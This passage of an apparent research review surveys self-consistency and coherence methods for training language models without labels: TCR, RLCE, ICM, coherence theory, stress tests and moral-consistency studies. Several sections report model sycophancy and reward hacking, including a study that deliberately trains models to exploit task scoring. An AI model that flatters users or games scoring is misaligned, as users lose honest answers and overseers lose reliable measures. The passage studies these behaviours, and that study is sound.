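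They trained Qwen3-14B with these rewards, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge, so the verdicts didn't come from the model being trained. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the untrained model scored 49.1%. Training on plain win rates raised the score to 51.6%, and training with TCR raised it to 52.9%. HodgeRank, an older method that finds the best-fitting scores for all the comparisons, reached 52.5%. Scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about one point. With five runs per method, TCR's lead over win rates is about twice its standard error, but its lead over HodgeRank is small enough to be noise. For Qwen3-8B, TCR led win rates by 0.6 points.

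It would be surprising if TCR made a large difference. On a set of responses with no cycles or ties, wins minus losses rises linearly with the win count, so TCR and win rates give the same reward after standardisation. Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 6.7% of sets of four responses with the prompt used for training. Unless cycles were much more common during training, TCR's whole advantage must come from a small share of the comparisons.

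Liu and colleagues argue that the graph removes noise better than repeated sampling, which averages verdicts on each pair without using verdicts on other pairs. They didn't run that comparison, so their data don't show a gain over repeated sampling. Repeated sampling would also test their main assumption, that cycles come mostly from random error. If a judge picks C over A in 51% of samples, the verdict is nearly random and dropping it loses little. If it picks C in 95% of samples, the cycle is part of the judge's stable preferences, and TCR would discard one of them.

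GPT-4.1 graded the answers on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded those on a writing test. The experiments used human preference data to measure the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, but not to check whether TCR's rankings matched human preferences more closely than the original verdicts did.

### Why a consistent ranking can still be wrong

A judge's verdicts can be free of cycles and still disagree with human preferences. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, except possibly when responses tie in length. Reversing all of a judge's verdicts leaves the number of cycles unchanged, but it would lower an 80% rate of agreement with people to 20%. Removing cycles guarantees only that some ranking fits the remaining verdicts, and any of the 24 possible rankings of four responses would meet that condition.

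Prompting can reduce cycles in a model's preferences without improving its judgment. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, its cycle rate fell from 6.7% to 2.3%, but its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

A cycle can even accurately describe a group's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any method that removes the cycle has to overrule the majority on at least one pair.

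In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that TCR removed were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assumed a single true ranking and independent random errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can form cycles, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative, and that TCR may then remove valid verdicts.

### Consistency compared with evidence

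In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) compared using agreement as a reward with using another source of reward, on questions about people. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four tasks: recognising sentiment in video clips (MOSEI), recognising humour (UR-FUNNY), explaining someone's intention (IntentQA), and following a preference that a user expressed earlier in a conversation (PrefEval).

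One reward came from universal self-consistency, with a frozen copy of the original model making the selection. Tasks with fixed labels used a majority vote instead.

The paper's method, reinforcement learning with comparative evidence (RLCE), scores answers on evidence, regardless of how often each occurs. For each pair of different answers, the frozen model writes claims that would favour one over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a claim for sarcasm might be that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen model then checks each claim against the clip or conversation. An answer's score is the share of claims supporting it that hold, minus the share of claims against it that hold. If two of three supporting claims and one of three opposing claims hold, the score is 0.33. The answer with the highest score receives the reward.

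The table gives average scores over three training runs. The direct judge is the frozen model deciding whether each answer is correct.

| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Universal self-consistency | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Direct judge | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| RLCE | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Universal self-consistency helped slightly on two tasks and lowered the average on the other two, although its PrefEval scores varied by about six points between runs. It did about as well as RLCE when users stated their preference outright (62.3% versus 61.6%), but much worse when the conversation only implied the preference (27.9% versus 84.4%).

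The comparison on PrefEval is uneven because the model that picked the most consistent response saw only the final question and the candidate responses, not the earlier conversation containing the user's preference. But access to the conversation doesn't fully explain the gap, since the direct judge also had it and reached only 46.7%. RLCE also depended on writing new claims as the model's answers changed. In a single run with a fixed set of claims, it scored 46.6%.

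Ong and colleagues also ran TTRL, which trains a model on the test questions and rewards answers that match the majority. The PrefEval score fell from 44.7% to 36.5% with four samples per question and to 18.3% with sixteen.

Ong and colleagues scored MOSEI and UR-FUNNY against the datasets' own labels, so RLCE's lead on sentiment and humour doesn't depend on a model's judgment. However, the UR-FUNNY test has only 224 clips, and they used labelled validation examples to choose which version of each trained model to test. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 nano judged whether each response was acceptable. For PrefEval, it checked that the response was helpful and didn't violate the stated preference without acknowledging it, but a response can pass both checks and still not be the one the user would have chosen.

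## Choosing labels that predict one another

The methods that remove contradictions from a model's own preference judgments compare its verdicts on a few responses at a time, while *internal coherence maximization* (ICM) looks for agreement across a whole dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM as a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably.

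ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Each item in the dataset is a claim to label true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM chooses labels so that each is easy to predict from the others, without using any correct labels. Wen and colleagues expect this to work because pretrained models have already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training only has to draw them out.

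### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose a dataset $D$ contains claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To test one label, ICM shows the model all the other claims with their labels, then the claim itself, and reads off the probability of $y_i$. *Mutual predictability* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\ln P_\theta\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\bigr)-I(D),$$

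where $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The logical rules are simple. For example, A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
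4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims must be true, and the same goes for the last two. The table gives scores for four possible labellings, based on made-up probabilities. The scores use $\alpha = 50$, the value Wen and colleagues start with, and count each contradictory pair twice, as their formula does.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Contradictory pairs | Score |
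|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The first two labellings are equally logical, since one is the reverse of the other. The first scores higher only because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The third doesn't follow any single concept, so its labels predict one another poorly.

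The last labelling has the best score but is useless. After reading three claims labelled "true", a model may give a high probability to a fourth "true" whatever the claim says, so identical labels can predict one another almost perfectly. The penalty for contradictions should prevent this, but here it subtracts only 4 points. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. Without the logical rules, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on one dataset but rarely did on another.

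### Searching for the labels

Two thousand claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight claims and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
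5. Keep the new set of labels if the score has risen. If it has fallen by $d$, keep the set with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose claim 2 is already labelled true. The search picks claim 4, and the model labels it true as well, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. If the model then labels claim 1 true, that label contradicts claim 2's. The repair step compares the two consistent options and keeps "false" for claim 1, because that label fits better with claim 4.

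The number $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues, which makes the search less likely to accept a worse score. A drop of 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Adding a label lowers the score unless it makes other labels more predictable. With $\alpha$ at 50, a label with a probability of 0.99 lowers the score by half a point, and one with a probability of 0.6 lowers it by about 26. The search therefore tends to start with claims whose labels have a high probability under the model.

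Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately when all eight initial labels were wrong, because later steps can correct earlier labels.

### Results against human and gold labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 2,000 to 2,600 labels per task. The 8-billion-parameter model judged whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct. The 70-billion-parameter model judged whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. It also judged which of two responses to a request from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless. The table gives accuracy in percent.

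| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Majority of ten GPT-4o samples | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

ICM came within about a point of the gold labels on the two tasks with right answers. It also beat GPT-4o's majority votes, which measure agreement on one claim at a time. On Alpaca, it beat human labels by 2.5 points. Each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority of four, so the human-trained model learned from noisier data. With 933 comparisons in the test, each score has an uncertainty of about three points.

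ICM also did well on a task that people find hard, which is telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and a model using ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time.

Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match ICM's accuracy. The models did substantially worse with these labels than with ICM's, so ICM's results weren't simply due to the models being robust to bad labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are easier to learn from because they fit the model's existing understanding of the task.

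### How much the search adds

Much simpler methods achieve most of the same gain. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which recovered 53–93% of the gap in accuracy between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Even wrongly labelled examples indicate what kind of task it is. They then used the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and applied the logical rules after each round. This recovered 83–100% of the gap, or 91–99% when they fine-tuned the model. Repeating predictions may raise mutual predictability indirectly, without ICM's compute-intensive search.

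They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. A user without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. But one of Wen's coauthors had replicated the original findings on a Claude model with separate code, so the method may be sensitive to set-up details.

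Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the logical rules for that dataset used the answer key. Answers to the same question had to share a label if the key gave them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers, so the rule requires them to share a label, and a model that labels one of them correctly also gets the other two right. This probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues report that removing the logical rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

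Fine-tuning on gold labels gained about ten points when the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing from the extra data, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at the larger size. They suggest that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, beyond drawing out what it already knows.

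### A reward model and an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot. Thousands of labelled examples would not fit in one prompt when the conversations were long, so they fine-tuned the model on the examples instead. They divided 5,000 pairs of responses into parts, fine-tuned the model on the labels for all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. They then used the resulting labels to train a reward model based on the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet.

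This reward model was about 79% accurate on RewardBench. A reward model trained on the same number of high-quality human labels did better on average, especially on two difficult sets of chat and mathematics comparisons. It reached 66% on those sets, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels did slightly better than the human ones.

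Each Claude 4 Sonnet reward model then guided the training of an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, not from people.

### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions with four open-weight models. On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

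The results were less even on ETHICS, which covers several moral theories. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues think the utilitarian questions are harder because they require weighing consequences, but their example requires little weighing. It asks whether an afternoon of hide and seek is more pleasant if a little brother giggles throughout or if he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Such questions may be hard because the model has to guess a fine distinction in people's taste. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous scenarios, so these scores provide little evidence about moral questions that divide people.

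Alizadeh and colleagues report that ICM also reduced social bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 identities and counted how often a model failed to affirm that a group had, or should have, a right. The failure rate was 12.0% for the pretrained models, 9.9% for the chat versions and 4.1% for ICM. But the correct label for every statement in this test is "true", so a search that gave every statement that label would score perfectly. ICM's lower rate could therefore reflect either less bias or uniform labelling, which its logical rules are meant to prevent.

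### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM shouldn't be able to solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only the preferred poem contains the word "sun". The instructions asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" explains that ICM can't find a person's preference for poems that mention the sun because the preference isn't salient to the model, whose idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. But a better search wouldn't solve the problem. Imagine a second person who always prefers the poem without the sun. The poems and instructions are the same for both people, so ICM has no reason to produce different labels for each. If its labels match the first person's taste on 70% of pairs, they match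 the second person's on 30%. Without labels from either person, ICM's average accuracy across the two is 50%, however well it searches.

People have written a great deal about helpfulness in general, so a pretrained model can learn what they usually mean by it. ICM can draw out a widely shared standard like this, but it can't reveal where a particular person departs from it.

### Coherence as a short description

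Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM can work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together:

$$\chi=\sum_n\log_2 P(y_n\mid x_n,\ \text{answers }1\text{ to }n-1).$$

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to describe the answers in a code that gives shorter descriptions to answers to which the model assigns higher probability.

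In one of their examples, a model predicts which sauces someone has with burgers and fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise with both, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on a burger (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries, with the same probabilities. But mayonnaise with both takes 1.74 bits to describe, while each of the other four combinations takes 2.51. Mayonnaise with both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although mayonnaise isn't the most likely answer to either question.

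Coherence can act as a regularizer, a penalty that stops a learner from fitting a few correct labels with a needlessly complicated set of answers. Suppose there are $N$ correct labels. The learner chooses the set of answers $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the }N\text{ labels}-\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2\mathcal P(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\mathcal P(\pi)$ is the probability of those answers under some prior, a distribution chosen in advance, and $\delta$ is the chance that the resulting guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when $\delta$ is very small, a lower bound on accuracy is highest if the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They also point out that the best lower bound doesn't imply the best accuracy in practice, and they didn't compare coherence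 with other regularizers.

The theorem doesn't cover ICM directly, because it assumes some correct labels and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect, since the pretrained model already reflects its training data. Their argument is heuristic. The theory also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's predictions, which is only approximately true of language models.

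ICM's score also differs from coherence because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the sauce example, each mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty, so mutual predictability is at its maximum, and it would stay there even if the model gave the pair a probability of only 1%. One of the other four combinations would then score higher on coherence, because it would take about 2 bits to describe, compared with 6.6 for mayonnaise twice. Mutual predictability can therefore favour an unlikely set of answers that support one another.

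Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree more closely on large datasets, where the earlier labels are usually enough to predict the next one. But a large dataset weakens coherence's protection against unlikely concepts, because an unlikely concept mainly makes the first few labels hard to predict. That adds a few bits, which hardly matter in a total over thousands of labels.

Coherent answers can also be false. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods unlikely, because they conflict with what the model has read. They require the true answers to be more coherent than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. Without labels, this may not be enough, because the search looks for the most coherent set, and a false set can still be more coherent than the true one.

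One experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that increasing coherence can change something other than accuracy. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, using its other answers as context. The science answers became more like the emotional ones, rather than the reverse, and the model eventually called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation". The researchers describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked.

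### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard test datasets are too easy for methods like ICM. In those datasets, truth is usually the most noticeable feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack one of these properties.

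They tested bootstrapping rather than ICM itself. Bootstrapping feeds predictions back as examples and takes less compute. They also tested several probes of the model's internal states. One was contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to a claim followed by "true" and the same claim followed by "false". Another was trained on correct labels for an easy task, in the hope that it would also work on a harder one.

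**More salient features.** The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness, except ensembles of probes based on principal components (the main directions in which the internal states vary). On a set of news comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping, the closest of these methods to ICM, failed on the political statements but not on the comments.

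The size of the effect depended on the distracting feature. When Canavan and colleagues added a line to mathematics problems saying that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then measured how well each method separated safe sequences from malicious ones. A probe trained on an easy task instead of these examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. No other method exceeded 0.75. Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On mathematics problems, two kinds of unsupervised probe did as well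 or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

**Questions without an answer.** They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means that the two sets of scores are equally spread. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, so its scores were about as extreme for the opinions as for the mathematics. This was true even of methods with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

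### Ensembles and easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined up to 256 probes, either random or based on principal components, hoping that at least some would capture the right concept. They reversed any probe that disagreed with the combined prediction more than half the time. Second, they used correct labels from an easy task to guide the choice of concept, either by training one probe on both objectives or by giving more weight to the probes that did best on the easy task.

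Neither remedy worked reliably, though they helped in some cases, most clearly when the ensembles of principal-component probes avoided the political-leaning error. On the mixture of mathematics and opinions, an ensemble weighted by easy examples was less accurate on the mathematics. If most probes in an ensemble respond to political leaning, combining them strengthens the political signal.

### When the wanted concept is the most salient

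These failures suggest that choosing labels by how well they fit together works only if the wanted concept is the most salient one that fits the data. Factual correctness fits the LIAR statements, but so does political leaning, and the logical rules don't favour either. The prompt can in principle favour one, but its wording wasn't enough for most of the methods.

The condition is hard to check because Canavan and colleagues have no independent measure of salience. They infer that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness because the methods chose it. A high ICM score doesn't help, since it shows that the labels follow some concept but not which one.

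Comparing ICM's labels with a few dozen correct ones would usually reveal a serious mistake. On 50 claims, labels that are 90% accurate would match about 45 of the correct labels, while labels for an unrelated concept would match about 25. But people must be able to judge those 50 claims, and Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks where they can't. Checking it on easier claims works only if the model applies the same concept to the hard ones.

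## A model trained on its own moral arguments

ICM chose moral labels that fit together. A team at Google DeepMind also tried to improve moral judgment without an answer key, but did so by training a model to argue well in the hope that it would then judge well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) report in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that the trained model gave firmer and more stable verdicts, but its moral judgment didn't improve.

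### Dilemmas from four novels

The researchers wanted dilemmas that left no room for compromise. They had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extract 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model wrote each one as a premise and two duties in formal logic. A logic solver, Z3, then checked that each duty was compatible with the premise but that the two duties couldn't both be met, and 156 dilemmas passed.

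For example, suppose a child is starving and the family has no legal way to get food. One duty requires stealing bread and the other forbids it, so either duty can be met, but not both. But the result depends on how the model writes the premise. The example in the extraction prompt says that the bread has already been stolen, which makes the second duty impossible to meet, so that example would fail the check. The solver also can't determine which duty matters more, which someone facing the dilemma needs to know.

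### A tournament with the model as judge

The model in training was Gemma-4 4B, a small open-weight model. Training worked like this:

1. Give the model a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks to argue from, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.
2. Have it write eight arguments, each with hidden reasoning followed by a visible answer.
3. Have the same model compare every pair of arguments in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons.
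4. Count a pair as a tie if the preferred argument changes with the order.
5. Estimate each argument's strength from the results, subtract a penalty for length, and make the arguments that beat the average of the other seven more probable.

If $s_i$ is the strength of argument $i$, the probability that it beats argument $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},$$

where $\nu$ is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With $\nu=2$, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie the rest.

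Training rewarded the model's visible answers and left its hidden reasoning out of the update, a method the researchers call *masked thinking*. They used it because rewarding answers can also change the reasoning behind them.

### How well the judge matched people

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had rated for quality. Before training, the 4B model picked the same argument in both orders on 66.5% of pairs, and 78.5% of those picks matched the human ratings. It therefore picked the higher-rated argument in both orders on about 52% of all pairs. The 31B model did so on about 72%, mostly because the order affected it less.

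The 4B model's consistent choices matched the human preference 55% of the time when the human ratings were close and 93% of the time when people strongly preferred one argument. The researchers conclude that the model rates argument quality like human annotators. That is fair for the two-thirds of pairs on which the model reached a stable verdict, but it leaves out the other third. No one rated the arguments that the model wrote during training, and a good argument can still support a bad conclusion.

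### Results on three benchmarks

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions each. Some are clear, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian or run them over. Others are ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die when she is in constant pain and wants to. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how often the model's choice changed when they swapped the order of the two actions.

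*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's self-image. ELEPHANT measures this partly by checking whether a response accepts a questionable premise. For example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A response that only gives tips accepts the user's framing, while one that points out that fear is useful challenges it. A later version also tests moral sycophancy by presenting the same conflict from each side, and a model fails if it tells both people that they aren't at fault.

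*MORABLES* (2025) pairs fables with their morals. The DeepMind team used 709 fables and had the model choose each moral from five options.

The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is for the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before | After | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
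| Verdict changes with order, clear scenarios | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tells both sides they aren't at fault | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Picks the right moral | 56.5 | 53.4 | – |

Training more than halved the effect of order on ambiguous scenarios and made the model's advice much more direct. Moral sycophancy hardly changed, but the model accepted the user's framing more often and became slightly worse at identifying morals. It also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

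The models scored their own responses for framing and indirectness. Gemma-4 31B then rescored the responses, and in its scores framing acceptance rose from 54.3% to 58.6% and indirectness fell from 11.2% to 0.6%. The two sets of scores give very different rates of framing acceptance, but both show an increase.

A model trained without masking and another trained on synthetic dilemmas instead of literary ones were both about as stable under reordering as the main model, but they told both sides they weren't at fault about four or five points more often. All these results come from one small model, with one training run per version, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

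### Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say a verdict has "consistency" if it stays the same after reordering, and "validity" if it withstands the user's premises and matches the reference moral. Consistency can improve without validity because a model becomes more stable when it becomes surer of either answer.

Suppose a model chooses the first of two actions with probability $q$, regardless of their order. Two independent answers differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 48% when $q$ is 0.6 but 9.5% when $q$ is 0.95 or 0.05. The model is equally stable in the last two cases, although it favours opposite actions. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes they counted may have been random variation rather than an effect of order.

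They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. They haven't tested this, but it fits the results of the four-example prompt, which produced the most stable and direct answers and a large rise in framing acceptance.

Stability didn't carry over to the model's other role, judging arguments. After training, its preference depended on the order of the two arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. On the remaining pairs, its choices matched the human ratings no more often than before.

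The distinction between consistency and validity is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The study counts moral sycophancy as a failure of validity, but measuring it requires only comparing two verdicts, with no reference answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) makes the same point, that favouring both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. The exception is a conflict in which nobody did anything wrong. So part of the finding is that consistency when the options were reordered didn't bring consistency when the narrator changed. Only the fables have reference answers, and recognising the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading comprehension.

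### Contradictions under a single moral framework

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked whether models apply one ethical framework consistently when the wording changes. They wrote nine questions for each of four scenarios, three in the style of each framework: deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three open-weight models each answered all 36 prompts once. Google's Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which can express that something is obligatory or permissible. The researchers then looked for conflicts between answers to the same scenario under the same framework.

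They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from seven of nine pairs of answers to one scenario, in which someone tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics, going by the results for each model and scenario. (The paper's own averages for the last two are higher, at 22% and about 14%.)

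Some of these conflicting answers can both be true. Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether it was right to lie to the mother and, in a separate question, whether it was right to tell her the truth. Its first answer was that this depended on motivations and consequences, and its second was that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because the two conditions aren't equivalent, but a solver like Z3 wouldn't find a contradiction between the answers.

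The study also has only one answer to each prompt, so it can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) supports the general concern with a larger set of questions. It reports that changing the question type made models markedly less consistent on the same ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios.

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model must be coherent before anyone can align it with a set of values. The DeepMind results are compatible with this claim, but they show why passing one consistency test isn't enough.

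### The case for training consistency anyway

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related inputs. This kind of consistency is closer to coherence than to the agreement rate. They reason that some failures are invisible in a single answer. For example, a sycophantic reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion.

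They propose a function $\phi$ that scores the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to two related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$. For sycophancy, the prompts would ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and $\phi$ would be 0 if the answers meant the same and −1 if they didn't. Training would maximise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary training objective, written so that higher is better, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. The ordinary objective is necessary because a model that answered "it depends" to everything would never contradict itself.

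Pres and colleagues argue that consistency makes a model more predictable and easier to audit, which could justify some loss of accuracy. They don't claim that it proves correctness. Suppose a model always sided with the parent in family disputes, whoever told the story. It would often be wrong, but an auditor could find the pattern in a few dozen verdicts and predict the next one. A model that sides with whoever is asking is harder to detect, because each user sees only a verdict in their own favor.

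This advantage depends on testing the right kind of consistency. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that an audit based on reordering would make their trained model look safer even though the model accepted more of what users told it. However, their tournament never rewarded consistent verdicts across narrators, so it doesn't test what Pres and colleagues propose.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested consistency training more directly by applying seven methods to open-weight models deliberately trained to misbehave. The models exploited flaws in a task's scoring less often in 63% of runs, but became less sycophantic in only 25%. One method trained a model to process a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would a neutral one. This method raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

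Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic on neutral prompts too, so training them to respond the same way in both cases reinforced the problem. Earlier researchers had applied the method to ordinary models, which usually aren't sycophantic on neutral prompts. Across the methods that train on a model's own outputs, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the Llama base models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training therefore seems safer when the behaviour it spreads is already good, and developers have to check that by other means.

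### Voting where people disagree

Majority voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but on a contested moral question it gives only the more common answer, without showing how the samples were split. Suppose 55% of people would refuse to help the mother in the MoralChoice example die, and a model's samples split the same way. A single sample gives the minority view 45% of the time. A majority vote over 101 samples returns "refuse" about 84% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 samples returns it more than 99.9% of the time. A chatbot that used the larger vote would give almost every user the same advice, with no sign that nearly half of people disagree.

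When the majority is right on an arithmetic problem, the discarded votes are errors, but on a moral question they may be reasoned opinions. Training on the majority answers would lose even more than taking the vote, because sampling the trained model would not recover the original split.

Voting on each question separately can also turn coherent views into an incoherent set. Suppose three people agree that an act is wrong only if it breaks a promise and breaking that promise is wrong.

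| | Does it break a promise? | Is breaking that promise wrong? | Is the act wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. The same can happen with three samples from a model.

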